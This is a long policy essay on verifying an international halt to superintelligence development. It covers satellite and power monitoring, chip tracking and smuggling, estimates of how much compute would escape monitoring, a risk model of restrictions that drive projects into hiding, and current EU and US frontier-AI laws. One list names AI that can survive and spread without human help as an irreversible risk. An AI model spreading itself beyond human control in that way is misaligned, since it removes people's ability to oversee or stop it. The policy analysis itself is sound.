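*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret data centres and training runs. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and heat. Power data can give a rough estimate of how much computing a site does, but the estimate is probably only good enough to catch large violations. Other industries also use a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to places like aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned them into data centres.

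Customs and bank records could reveal a sudden rise in chip imports or an unusually large purchase. They are less useful for chips that a country makes for itself. They may also miss small buyers, since the price of 16 H100s is an ordinary sum for organised crime.

Informants can reveal things that satellites can't. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. The draft agreement leaves out payment because a government might see it as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

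In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that informants would be reliable when the stakes are high. A state can hire only loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this doubt, since tens of thousands of people worked on it for years before other governments formally protested. But the treaty it broke had no routine inspections, so an AI agreement with inspectors might do better. Small groups like Aum can also silence people through violence.

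Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover each other's gaps. If five methods each missed half of all hidden projects, and their failures were independent, only about 3% would escape all five. But the failures are probably not independent, because a very small project is hard to see from space, uses little power, buys few chips and employs few people who might talk. The combined methods are therefore much better at finding a hidden project the size of a company than one the size of a cult.

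### Proving that nothing is hidden

A government can easily prove that it has a data centre by showing it to inspectors, but proving that it has no others is much harder. Harack and colleagues point out that this difficulty matters even when everyone is honest, because a country that can't be sure its rival has stopped may be unwilling to stop.

Because the supply of AI chips is limited, governments could work out the most that hidden projects might have. If factory records show that the world has made 10 million AI chips, and inspectors can account for 9.9 million, then hidden projects can have at most 100,000 between them, however well they hide. This limit depends on accurate production records, and a secret chip factory would make it wrong. Even a small missing share can be a large number of chips.

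Governments would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. The same chips can run a chatbot or train a new model, and satellite images can't show which they are doing. Spies might find out, but a government that revealed what they had learned might expose the spies.

Harack and colleagues propose that special equipment in each data centre should compute a short code from the data passing through its network. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data afterwards. Later, the operator would send the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had inspected and where neither could secretly copy the data. Computers there would check that the data matched the code and that the work had followed the rules.

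By one estimate, governments could not reliably verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Such verification would make it much harder for a company to misuse chips that inspectors already know about, but it would not help inspectors find unregistered chips.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

Large numbers of chips already reach places they are not supposed to. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, despite American export controls. Such a wide range is a sign of how little anyone knows about this trade.

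The estimate shows how badly chip controls can fail when the destination country has no reason to enforce them. Under the draft agreement, China would help find these chips, which should make smuggling harder. Chips already in the country would still be difficult to trace, because smuggled goods tend to leave few accurate records. A criminal group could also buy from the same smugglers.

Chips that reported their own location would make hidden projects easier to find. Some chips, including the H100, already contain a secret digital key that could prove their identity. Chipmakers could add location tracking to existing chips with new software, but owners could decline to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with important security updates. They expect this to work better against individuals than against states.

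For new chips, Barnett wants a location check that is always on, so that a chip stops working if its location can't be verified. A check that the owner can switch off does little against someone who wants to hide. No dependable version exists yet. The draft agreement cites an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop checks that could withstand tampering by a capable state, though weaker versions would be possible within months. In late 2025, when the estimate was over a year old, the agreement's authors knew of no significant progress since it was made.

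Countries may also distrust chips with built-in checks. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to examine every part of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A buyer therefore can't be certain that the chips don't also contain something harmful. Armies would also object to revealing where their chips are, because an enemy could use the information to choose targets. These objections matter less for chips sold to ordinary companies, so governments could start with those. But new chips would take several more years to make up a large part of the world's supply.

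### How many chips would escape

One member of the MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Some owners would hide chips before the agreement began, and others might combine large numbers of gaming cards. The number of unmonitored chips should fall over time as they wear out, provided no new ones escape monitoring.

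Even the low figure would be dangerous if one group had all the chips. If the chips achieved 40% of their top speed for 100 days, they would perform:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 34 times the level at which the agreement bans training, and the group would pass that level on the third day. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the group's total would be about a third of that. A group that also knew a leading company's methods could therefore train a model fairly close to today's frontier. With 500,000 chips it could reach 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

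But one group probably wouldn't have them all. Governments are most likely to find large sites, such as a building with 10,000 chips, so most of the chips they missed would be in much smaller lots with different owners. If each lot had 16 chips, there would be 625 lots. At the speed assumed above, a single lot would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone could try to buy up the lots, but each seller might be an informant or an undercover police officer. The owners could instead train a model together over the internet, which is becoming easier as decentralised training improves. Barnett has since suggested limiting how much memory an unregistered cluster may have, to make this harder.

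A government is the main exception, because it could set aside 10,000 chips before signing the agreement, keep them at a military site and refuse to let inspectors in. A large company might manage something similar with its government's help. The leakage estimate is therefore fairly reassuring about cults and criminals but much less so about secret state projects.

### The drug cartel objection

In an online discussion of the agreement, one reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels are rich, interested in unusual weapons and hard to defeat. The reader expected a ban to leave many chips without a legal use, and thought a surprising number of AI researchers might join a cartel if they could no longer work legally. A cartel might then see superintelligence as a way to defeat the governments chasing it.

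The MIRI team replied that most chips would still have a legal use, because companies could go on running existing models, so owners would have a good reason to keep their chips registered instead of selling them cheaply to criminals. Governments would also crack down on smuggling. Few people know how to build a frontier model, so a cartel would have to recruit from a small group, most of whom would face strong pressure from friends, colleagues and the police not to join.

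The point about chips is the strongest part of this reply. Ten thousand H100s would have cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, which a large cartel might be able to afford. Buying that many unnoticed and powering them all in one place would be much harder. Governments have failed to stop the drug trade, but people can produce drugs in many places, whereas advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories.

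The point about expertise is weaker than it was. Mirendil, for example, needed only one researcher and a team of AI agents to train its coding model. The agreement would leave existing AI agents in use, so a cartel might need far fewer experts than an AI company did a few years ago, although it would still need someone with good judgement.

It's also unclear why a cartel would want to build a superintelligence. One that it couldn't control would threaten its leaders, and the customers it depends on for income, as much as anyone else. A cartel that didn't believe in that danger might still try, but it seems more likely to use existing models for fraud and hacking. That would be cheaper, and the agreement would do little to prevent it.

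### Research that needs few chips

Controls on chips would not stop people from inventing better training methods. The MIRI team concedes that about two-thirds of the recent innovations in one early study needed no more computing power than 16 H100s provide, so chip limits alone would have stopped only about a third of them. This is a serious problem for the agreement because better methods weaken its training limits.

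The list of approved methods would help somewhat. A researcher might invent a method on a few chips, but could not test it above 10²² FLOP on registered chips without inspectors noticing. Such tests matter because improvements to tiny models often fail on large ones, as Magic found. A hidden project with enough unregistered chips could still run the tests.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and decentralised training that could escape monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. The auditors have a precedent in the two government inspectors resident at every American nuclear power plant.

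Officials might be able to watch the most important people. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. One member of the team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. If training efficiency now triples each year, it would then grow only about 1.4 times a year, and a hundredfold improvement would take more than 12 years instead of about four.

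That would be very useful, but it rests on what the team member calls a gut estimate. Other people might take over the work, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and some researchers might move to countries that are hard to monitor. The team also admits it doesn't yet have a good definition of the research it wants to restrict. Without one, officials would have a lot of freedom to decide whom to investigate.

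The plan also depends on people doing the research. Barnett warns that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the work themselves. A government could interview 500 scientists, but it has no way to check what every copy of a model is doing once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Stopping a project once someone finds it

Finding a hidden project only helps if somebody then stops it. The Japanese police had sarin residue from Aum's site four months before the subway attack. An AI project could move faster, since a cluster of 1,000 chips in the table above reaches the banned level of training in 12 days.

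If the project is inside a member country, the police can raid it and seize the chips. Against a foreign government, members would usually begin with diplomacy and sanctions. The agreement would allow them, as a last resort, to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or destroy its hardware by force. The other members would promise not to retaliate, as long as the attack was necessary and limited to stopping the project.

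Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are a precedent, but not a very encouraging one. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer program to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also have nuclear weapons.

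Scher and colleagues say that a single superintelligence outside the agreement would be about as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war. By that standard, an agreement that worked as well as the nuclear treaty would be a failure, because some states have escaped nuclear controls. But no terrorist group or criminal gang has ever built a nuclear bomb, so the nuclear record is much more encouraging about non-state groups.

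Mistakes could also do great harm. The United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a secret AI project might be even harder to judge, because a data centre can have many innocent uses. The draft requires the executive council to review each attack, but only after it has happened.

### Whether governments are running out of time

In August 2026 Barnett argued that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He listed 15 possible causes and sorted them by how easily governments could undo them.

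| Could governments undo it? | Causes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less computing or gain more from running longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; better decentralised training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power between countries |
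| Possible | Owners evading the monitoring of their chips; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; a lack of willingness to punish violations |

Most of the causes in the last row are political, and people can change their minds about politics. The causes in the first row are mostly knowledge or software, which are very hard to take back once they have spread. Barnett concludes that waiting for political agreement is risky, because chip controls may no longer work by the time governments agree. He also doesn't expect a clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a new model what it will be able to do.

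He therefore recommends steps that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments would track existing chips, put location checks in new ones, keep chip production concentrated and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. He says these steps would cost relatively little now. Many would also help governments that never wanted a halt, by making it harder for criminals to collect chips in secret.

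One of his proposals is to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to track, but a less obvious drawback is that it would give a few big companies more control over who can use AI. Universities and small firms would depend on those companies, and supporters of open models fear this kind of concentration.

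The argument is also hard to test. Barnett gives no probabilities or dates for his 15 causes, and someone could use the lack of a clear warning to justify almost any precaution at any time. But the basic asymmetry seems right. Governments can stop tracking chips if they later decide they didn't need to, but if they wait to start, they may never find the chips that people have already hidden. For small groups, better algorithms are probably the most important of his causes, because each improvement reduces the number of chips a group would have to hide.

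## Whether restrictions drive dangerous research out of sight

Hidden AI projects will be harder to find if the rules give more people a reason to hide, and many critics of a ban on superintelligence expect it to do so. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) replies to a public statement, signed by over 30,000 people, that called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports building it. The essay concludes that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it". The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004). He warned that giving up broad areas of technology would push the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with all the expertise.

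The objection to restrictions combines three claims. The first is that restrictions push work abroad; Mindplex expects China to speed up and gain a monopoly. The second is that they push work underground, into secret state programmes or criminal groups using leaked code. The third is that hidden work is less careful, so it leads to more accidents and misuse.

The essay's writer would oppose a ban anyway, because he considers creating superintelligent "mind children" a cosmic duty. But the three claims don't depend on that belief, and many people who don't share it find them convincing.

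### When control backfires

Control makes some projects safer and may make others more dangerous by driving them into hiding. To compare the two effects, let:

- r be the risk of catastrophe from each project without control
- s be the risk from each project under supervision
- f be the share of projects that go into hiding
- c be a hidden project's chance of reaching a dangerous capability, as a fraction of an open project's chance
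- h be the risk from a hidden project that is as likely as an open one to reach that capability.

Control reduces the average risk per project when

(1 − f)s + fch < r

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 1%, s is 0.2%, f is 20% and h is 5%. The projects that obey contribute 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.16%. If hidden projects are a tenth as likely as open ones to reach a dangerous capability, they add 0.2 × 0.1 × 5%, or 0.10%. The total is 0.26%, about a quarter of the risk without control. But if hidden projects are as likely as open ones to reach it, they add 1%, and the total is 1.16%, more than the 1% risk without control.

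| Share of projects that hide | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22% | 0.32% | 0.44% |
| 20% | 0.26% | 0.66% | 1.16% |
| 50% | 0.35% | 1.35% | 2.60% |

These differences add up over many projects. If there are 100 independent projects and a fifth of them hide, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23% when c is 0.1 and 69% when c is 1, compared with 63% without control.

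The objection depends on hidden projects' chance of success as well as their carelessness. In this example, a hidden project with the same chance of success as a supervised one is 25 times as dangerous. But if c is below 0.2, ch is smaller than r, so control helps even if every project goes into hiding. The Mindplex essay discusses at length how many projects would hide and how badly they would behave, but says much less about whether they would succeed. It even stresses that technology giants are spending billions on AI, which makes it hard to see how a drug cartel could build a superintelligence from leaked code.

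The value of c depends on the project. It is probably very low for a small group that trains a frontier model from scratch, much higher for one that adapts a downloaded model, and perhaps close to 1 for a powerful state that cheats. One such state could matter more than hundreds of small groups, which an average over all projects would not show.

The formula also leaves out projects that give up. Even in the bad case, where the total is 1.16%, control would slightly reduce the risk if one project in seven stopped and the rest split between obeying and hiding as before. A ban would also slow research for everyone, so hidden projects would have fewer new methods to copy. But it would slow work on defences too, and in a long halt a hidden project might eventually overtake the lawful ones.

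Supervision also might not make the lawful projects safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In one example with three uses, setting a weak safety standard for the specialists alone made the final product less safe in two of them. This can happen if the company leaves safety to the specialists. The model simplifies the market, but its result is a reason not to assume that s is always below r.

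The law's design affects how many people hide their work. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), severe limits on access to AI models tend to push people towards informal channels and foreign providers. A lawful alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, keeps more of them where someone can audit their work, though people who specifically want to avoid oversight will still leave.

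A very broad ban could drive research out of sight. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid people to develop or possess any system with even one listed trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can already do this. A law that criminalized the use of ordinary tools would give many harmless researchers a reason to hide, and the police would have more people to sort through.

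Governments might also misjudge the effect of restrictions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that when risk moves from visible developers to hidden ones, harm can appear to fall in the regulated area while it rises elsewhere. Officials can count the projects they license, but they can only guess how many are hidden.

### Moving abroad

Projects that move abroad need a separate term in the formula because they aren't necessarily hidden. Suppose that 20% of projects hide, with c at 0.1, and another 20% move to a country with no AI rules, where they carry the original risk of 1%. The total risk is then 0.42%, made up of 0.12% from the projects that obey, 0.10% from the hidden ones and 0.20% from those that move. Moving makes control less useful, but it raises the risk above the level with no control only if projects become more dangerous abroad than they were at home before the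 rules.

AI companies have an interest in making the threat of relocation sound serious. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing the country with the weakest rules, will drive AI development to places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this and calls the idea that Chinese AI is a "wild west" largely a myth. A frontier developer that left the United States would need to find enough chips, power and skilled staff elsewhere. Smaller teams could move much more easily, since they can rent chips from almost anywhere.

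The worry is more convincing when one country acts alone. The AI critic Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes the bill, partly because he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban would be "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. This partly answers the objection, though the government might not reach any.

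In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any country that took the threat of superintelligence seriously would want to join a treaty out of fear for its own survival. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons on its enemies. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law. If building a superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a country's intention never to use it as a weapon would not prevent those deaths. The argument therefore depends on governments being convinced of the danger, and one unconvinced government with enough chips could defeat the treaty.

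### Technologies that people held back

Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts studied three technologies that people avoided or slowed down despite large potential benefits. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from his work.

The first is geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate to limit global warming. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research, mainly through a taboo rather than a law. The editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than 20-fold. This suggests that the taboo had stopped scientists from doing the work, or at least from publishing it. AI Impacts reports no secret programme.

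Formal regulation has restricted nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Fewer plants also meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so restricting use slowed the technology's development. American projects did not necessarily move to France, which continued to build reactors under different rules. Nobody could have hidden a commercial power station, so nuclear power provides little evidence about whether restrictions drive research into secrecy.

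In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks a company that defied the rules might have lost all its standing in medicine. Drug companies have a strong reason to obey because they depend on doctors and regulators, while a cult has no comparable reputation to protect.

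Restriction therefore reduced all three kinds of work, with little sign that it drove any of them underground. But AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so the collection can't show how often restraint fails. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that the group had not investigated. It was also unclear who would have profited from the three technologies, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt the lessons for AI. AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn a great deal.

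Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments wanted them badly. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them, so restriction clearly reduced their spread. It also drove some programmes into hiding, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's network moved centrifuge technology from Pakistan to other countries. But the hidden programmes were generally slow, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, 61 years after the United States. In the formula, f was above zero even among governments, but c was low for a long time.

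### The gene-edited babies

The objection fits the case of He Jiankui much better. This biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, edited the DNA of human embryos to make children resistant to HIV. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes how he secretly assembled a team in 2016 and later recruited eight couples using forged ethics papers. People with HIV could not lawfully use assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests for them. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls on YouTube, and soon afterwards he revealed that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

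The work was careless as well as secret. Neither twin had the exact genetic change the team wanted, and both had unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. The consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research". The team also used a safe method to prevent fathers from passing HIV to their children, so editing exposed the girls to risks for no clear medical benefit.

It is less clear that the rules made He Jiankui careless, since someone willing to forge ethics papers would probably have taken risks in the open too. Anyone who estimates r from respectable laboratories and h from people like He will therefore exaggerate the harm that control does, because some of the difference between r and h would have existed without any rules.

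He had government support and stakes in several companies, and he had told many colleagues what he intended to do. Nobody stopped him, and he revealed the births himself because he expected praise. Someone who wanted to avoid attention might have kept the work hidden for much longer.

China's guidelines against implanting edited embryos were not legally binding at the time. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. *Human genome editing* reports that he and two embryologists who worked with him pleaded guilty. China later wrote an explicit ban into its criminal law. *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act* argues that harsher penalties would probably not deter people like him, since he already faced prison.

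The rules do seem to hold back other people. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries, 70 had clear policies against using edited embryos to produce children, and none allowed it, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov openly wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but had not done so because the authorities there had not given permission. Zou and colleagues also note that some people see He's experiment as "ethical dumping", the practice of moving unethical research to countries with weaker rules. That description fits him poorly, since he was working in his own country, although his team included foreigners.

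By 2026 some companies were openly working towards making gene-edited babies, despite the ban. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that is testing its editing technology on cells and wants to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another start-up, Preventive, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026). Two other American embryo-editing companies closed within a year, but one had run out of money and the other broke up in a dispute between its founders.

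| Technology | Did restriction reduce the work? | Did the work move? | Did it go into hiding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Nuclear power | Yes, in some countries | Not clearly | No |
| Challenge trials | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, through Khan's network | Yes, in several states |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Perhaps a little | Yes, at least once |

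Allowing the early research keeps companies like Origin Genomics where regulators can see them, but it also makes the banned step easier for someone like He Jiankui. More efficient training methods pose the same problem in AI, because hidden groups can copy what lawful researchers publish.

### Restricting research on methods

In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the "only outlaws" objection. No law, they accept, can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and some might share results through an underground network. But they argue that such a network would be much slower than today's legal research, which has billions of dollars behind it. They would restrict research on more powerful and efficient methods as well as large training runs, and they want police to pursue underground networks as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching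 uranium in a garage.

This is an attempt to lower c in the formula, because a hidden group that can read about every improvement doesn't have to make its own. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a single 2017 paper that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips, and fear that a later paper could do the same for ordinary computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Of the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences, 70 would continue if 99.9% obeyed, and 700 if 99% did. Either number is small enough to slow progress a great deal, but the people who continued would not be a random sample. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people in the industry who think humanity should give way to AI, and those people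 may be both skilled and hard to deter. The gene-editing record offers only limited support for the guess, because making an edited baby takes patients and a clinic, whereas someone can work on an algorithm alone at home.

Restrictions would do serious harm to open science. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually does the same for a medical or scientific model, so officials couldn't easily suppress only the dangerous use. The American think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the Sanders–Casar bill partly because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. Universities and small companies would lose the most from a ban on publication alone, because they rely on published methods, while large companies could continue their research in private. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid that unfairness by restricting the companies' research as well, but this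 would make the total loss larger.

Officials would also struggle to tell which papers are dangerous. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a censor at the time would have had little reason to think it dangerous. A rule broad enough to stop it would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

Kurzweil, like Kapoor and Narayanan, thinks openness helps defenders, and he credited it with keeping software viruses largely under control. This is a good argument for publishing research on software flaws, which people can repair, but a much weaker one for publishing a method that would let thousands of groups train a superintelligence, because nobody knows of a fix that could be published with it.

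Secrecy would also deprive governments of information. He Jiankui's colleagues learned of his plans because scientists talk to one another, even though they failed to act. Published papers help governments estimate how many chips a dangerous model would need, and so where to set limits. If researchers stopped publishing, hidden groups would have less to copy, but governments would know less about what those groups could do with their chips.

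## What current and proposed laws reach

Most AI laws rely on developers to report themselves. They usually define a powerful model by the amount of computing used to train it, and leave the developer to calculate that amount. This approach works better on a company with customers and lawyers than on a group that wants to stay hidden.

### The laws in force

The EU AI Act has the widest reach. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of its training data and follow EU copyright law, even if they work outside the EU. The European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have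 until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and order the provider to withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

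The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The Commission therefore doesn't depend entirely on developers reporting themselves, but somebody has to notice the model first, which is unlikely if a group never offers it to anyone.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each such model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers,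 but the law gives no official the power to stop a model.

SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers and lets members of the public report incidents. Both can help the state learn of problems a company doesn't report. But a theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might not hear that a criminal group had stolen a model until the group had used it.

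At the rental prices used earlier, reaching the European threshold would cost about $14 million in computing, and reaching the Californian one about $140 million. The Californian threshold may already be too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so California's rules for individual models may not apply to most of what a leading company sells. Its rules for developers would still cover Anthropic if just one of the company's models had passed the threshold.

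New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

The federal government has had no general reporting law for frontier models since President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. It has also tried to stop states from making their own rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every such attempt since December 2025. Federal officials have become more worried about AI since April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after months in which the White House dismissed the national security risks. In June, Trump signed an order that moved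 towards oversight of the most powerful models on national security grounds.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI and had passed none of them. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The first proposal, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act in July.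 Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

In the July version, anyone who trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. These would include any theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Further duties would depend on a developer's size over the previous three years, as Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

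- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a public safety framework, a yearly audit and a place on a federal register.
- One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety continuously.

The revenue tests miss companies that have no sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, could spend billions of dollars and still escape the audit. SB 53's revenue test has the same weakness. Stix and colleagues worry about exactly this kind of company, one that keeps its models to itself.

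The thresholds could also become outdated. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. As training methods improve, dangerous models could require less computing power than the threshold, and officials would have to ask Congress to lower it. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its own threshold.

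The July bill did include a strong emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Critics of licensing would want narrow criteria and quick appeals, and this power is closer to that than an open-ended power to refuse approval would be.

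The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models. Officials could then stop a model before copies spread, but a company could avoid review by using a dangerous model privately instead of releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem better, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed too dangerous. Officials could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, and they call the draft the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with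 support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it.

Apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the efficiency of training methods tripled every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time. But the delay would give the government time to hire the evaluators it would need. Discussing a different plan for checks before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency behind it. It adds that with roughly five frontier companies to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

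The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability gives a rich company a reason to be careful even where no inspector is looking. It is weaker against small developers, because a firm with $50 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay only 5% of it, and a criminal group that nobody can identify would pay nothing.

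| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main coverage | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Sale or release in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, in the July version | Development, release or use in an emergency, in the July version |
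| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers of advanced models | Release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | Release, and capability growth beyond set limits |

None of these rules provides a way to search for hidden projects, as the draft treaty for an international halt does. A developer who failed to register would be breaking the law, which would give the police grounds to act, but finding the project would still depend on informants, intelligence agencies or luck.

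### Open weights and China

Mozilla reports that Washington's 2026 debate over open-weight models ended without a ban. Americans can therefore still publish and download the weights, and criminal groups face no new barrier to obtaining the best open-weight model.

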